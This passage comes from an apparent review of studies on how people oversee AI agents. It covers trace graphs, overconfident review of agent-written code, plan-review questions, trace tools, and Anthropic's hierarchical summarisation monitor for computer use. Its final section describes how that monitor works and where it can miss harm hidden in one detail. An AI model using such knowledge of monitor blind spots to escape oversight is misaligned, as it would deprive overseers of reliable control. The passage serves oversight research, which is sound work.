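| The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

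The graph helped most with the mixed-up articles, where the error changed the route that information took. It barely helped with the fictional place, because the graph looked normal and only the content was wrong. In the book task, participants could see two branches leading to two sheets and notice that a third was missing. People in the fault-tree experiments tended to overlook missing branches, but participants in the book task had read a description of the task and had reason to expect three.

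The review task is the closest to the clinic's problem. The agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the reviews already there, but then ignored them and added every review, including the old ones. Reading the existing reviews and adding reviews both look right in a list of steps, but the graph was missing the arrow that should have connected them. Two people noticed and four did not, which suggests that even when reviewers can see the dependencies, they still have to work out which ones should be there.

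Every task in this study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The graph may have made people better at telling good work from bad, or it may just have made them more suspicious. The study would have needed some tasks without errors to tell which. The graph also gave people information about individual steps that the chat window lacked, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

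How participants used the information also seems to have mattered. They reached the right verdict in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared one source with another, such as the request with the spreadsheet, but in only 5 of the other 23. Two participants examined only the graph, and both were wrong. The comparison itself is a plausible cause, although careful people may be more likely to compare sources and also more likely to succeed for other reasons. One participant who didn't compare sources saw three CVs go in and three rows come out, and assumed that the agent had screened the candidates properly.

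Wu and colleagues put all the steps on one level, and opening a box revealed data rather than smaller steps, so they did not test a hierarchy. The tasks were also short, with at most ten steps in a row. Their result is better evidence for showing each step's inputs and outputs than for nesting steps inside one another.

### Sure of the wrong code

People can also be overconfident without any special display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), the silent defects were in short functions that a coding agent wrote, and they passed the automatic checks that the 36 participants had to run. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they fixed or missed the defect, and seeing their results halfway through the session didn't make their later ratings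 much more accurate.

The researchers traced how far each review got before it failed:

| Stage | Reviews that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways, such as reading and editing the code directly. The largest drop came between the first two stages. Nearly everyone checked something, but many reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to review its own code.

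One function kept a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent had not written it to subtract refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would immediately see that the balance wasn't zero. Dividing the function into boxes would not have led anyone to try that test, although a box labelled "refunds" might have been a useful hint.

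People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught the defect than their ratings of how sure they felt. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But the ratings were mainly useful when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people rate themselves higher than others do. An employer deciding which approvals to recheck might learn more by asking reviewers "Did you check this one less carefully than usual?" than by asking how confident they are.

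### Asking what a step takes for granted

A reviewer who checks an AI's plan may catch a mistake before it spreads to later work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. After a simple warm-up, each plan was a flat list of six steps. Three of the plans had an error: one contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

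After giving a first opinion, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one of its steps. Others chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then gave a final opinion and wrote feedback.

People accepted flawed work least often after the question about assumptions and most often after the "what if" question. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. This is evidence that the question about assumptions works better than the "what if" question, but not that either works better than asking nothing.

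A second analysis in the article, which adjusts for the task and the person, appears to show the opposite. In it, the assumption question lowered the odds of an accurate judgement to 0.45 times those of the control group (*p* = 0.002). However, this analysis ranks all four groups in the exact reverse of their order in the raw results. It also suggests that the flawed plans were easier to judge than the sound ones, again contrary to the raw results. Both reversals would occur if the model had predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the assumption question did lead to more accurate judgements than asking nothing.

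The clinic's plan suggests why such a question could help with cross-part errors. If the manager asks what step 4.2 assumes, she learns that it assumes nobody will need anything on the spare disk after day two. That assumption is missing from the interface of box 4, and it points her towards the backup. If she asks instead what would happen if step 4.2 failed, she learns only that the disk would not be wiped, an outcome that would protect the clinic.

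The questions also led people to inspect steps of the plan that they had not previously examined. When Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 other people at work, only four read the plan before turning to the draft. In the main experiment, however, participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked, because they rated the two questions together as the most helpful even though the combination did not significantly reduce their acceptance of flawed work.

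Another approach is to involve users in making the plan, so that they know it before the agent starts. He, Demartini and Gadiraju studied this in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, this involvement did not support appropriate trust, the kind that leads people to accept correct work and reject incorrect work.

Approving a plan leaves many details of how the work is done undecided. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. One had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan, but later found a mistake in how it had carried out the work. Another discovered by accident that an agent had used a sample of 20 in an experiment that called for 2,000. Both agents could have made these errors while following every step of an approved plan.

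### Looking things up and feeling informed

Suh and colleagues designed Atlas for researchers who return to an agent after it has worked unsupervised for hours. It displays the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and a node for each of the agent's turns. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why it ruled them out. The user sees an overview by chapter when zoomed out and can zoom in to see the individual paths.

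This is a true hierarchy, and unlike the clinic's plan, it lets a reviewer see some of what the agent decided not to do. If the clinic's agent had considered buying a second disk and ruled it out, an Atlas-like view would have shown the rejected option and the reason, which might have made the manager think about what was on the first disk. The tree can't show an option that the agent never considered.

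Fourteen researchers each reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat and a collection of files, and had the full transcript for both. With Atlas, they reported understanding the agent's decisions, its outputs and their connection to the research goal better, and they found the work much less demanding. These are self-reported ratings, which may not reflect how well people find errors. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants felt more confident with a new display but caught exactly as many errors as before. Atlas can also arrange the agent's papers and findings in six other ways, such as a table or a timeline, so the tree may account for only part of the improvement in ratings.

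In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested what people could find out from a trace instead of asking how well they understood it. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, including how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They used either AgentGUI, which has separate tabs for a timeline, a feed of activities and the technical details, or an existing dashboard with the same kinds of information. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One person's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for some of the gap in accuracy.

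Speed matters to someone who supervises many agents. But people knew from these questions what to look for, as in the diagram experiments, and the researchers also told them where to find the relevant information. A manager using AgentGUI could probably learn quickly when an agent had wiped a disk, but she would still have to think to ask whether anyone needed what was on it.

The views in these studies differ in how much nesting they contain, and the studies differ in what they measured.

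| View | Is it nested? | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI trace | Yes: task, plan steps, actions | Whether the final result was right, with no other display for comparison |
| Flowchart | Slightly: frames around repeated actions | Accuracy, time and preference |
| Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace | Partly: a checklist that leads to the details | Accuracy, time and confidence |
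| Graph of steps (Wu and colleagues) | No: all steps on one level | Accuracy and understanding |
| Plans with questions (Ghosh and colleagues) | No: a list of six steps | Accuracy, effort and perceived helpfulness |
| AgentGUI | Barely: mostly tabs with different amounts of detail | Speed and accuracy at looking up facts, and effort |
| Atlas | Yes: a tree with an overview by chapter | Ratings of understanding and effort |

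There is the least evidence about error finding for the most clearly hierarchical views. The clearest improvement came from a graph that showed every step on one level and drew the connections between them. This fits the diagram experiments, in which readers generally did at least as well when the steps stayed visible. However, the agent studies were too small and too different from one another to establish that flat views are better.

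### When no single record shows the problem

Reviewers can't rely on a flat view when there is far more material than anyone could read. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake clicks. The records of these two uses can look identical, and the fraud becomes apparent only when someone looks at many records together.

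Automatic filters usually judge one interaction at a time, so they are badly suited to harm of this kind. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a system that Anthropic runs alongside such filters. It works in three stages:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of words and images, into a structured summary of a few hundred words or fewer. The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects on the real world.
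2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions.
3. A member of staff reads the report. If she agrees that it suggests abuse, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

This is the best case for hierarchy in any of these studies, because here the hierarchy exposes a problem that spans many parts. Anthropic's system shortens each record so that hundreds can be read together, whereas the four specialists who each read one of the clinic's boxes never combine their facts. The system can also flag things its instructions don't explicitly cover, as it did with attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

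Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original records and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. If a report drew on 300 summaries of that quality, about six would leave out something important. These omissions would hardly affect the detection of a click farm, because hundreds of other summaries would show the same behaviour, but they could hide a harm that depended on one detail in one record.

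The fault in the clinic case depends on such a detail. Even a good summary of box 1 might well omit that the backup was on the spare disk, because that seems unimportant until someone reads box 4.

Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports highly reliable in practice, but acknowledge that they are harder to evaluate. Staff opened the original records only when a report suggested abuse, so they could detect false alarms more easily than missed abuse. Reading the full records of some randomly chosen users with clean reports would help staff find missed abuse, though it would take time and intrude on those users' privacy.

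The researchers did not test whether reviewers catch more abuse with the summaries than without them. At this scale, reviewers without summaries would have to rely on filters and small samples, so even an imperfect hierarchy may well be an improvement. Anyone who adapted the method to long plans would need to tell the summarising model to keep every disk, account and deadline that another step might depend on. The summaries would therefore get longer as the plan's parts depended more on each other.
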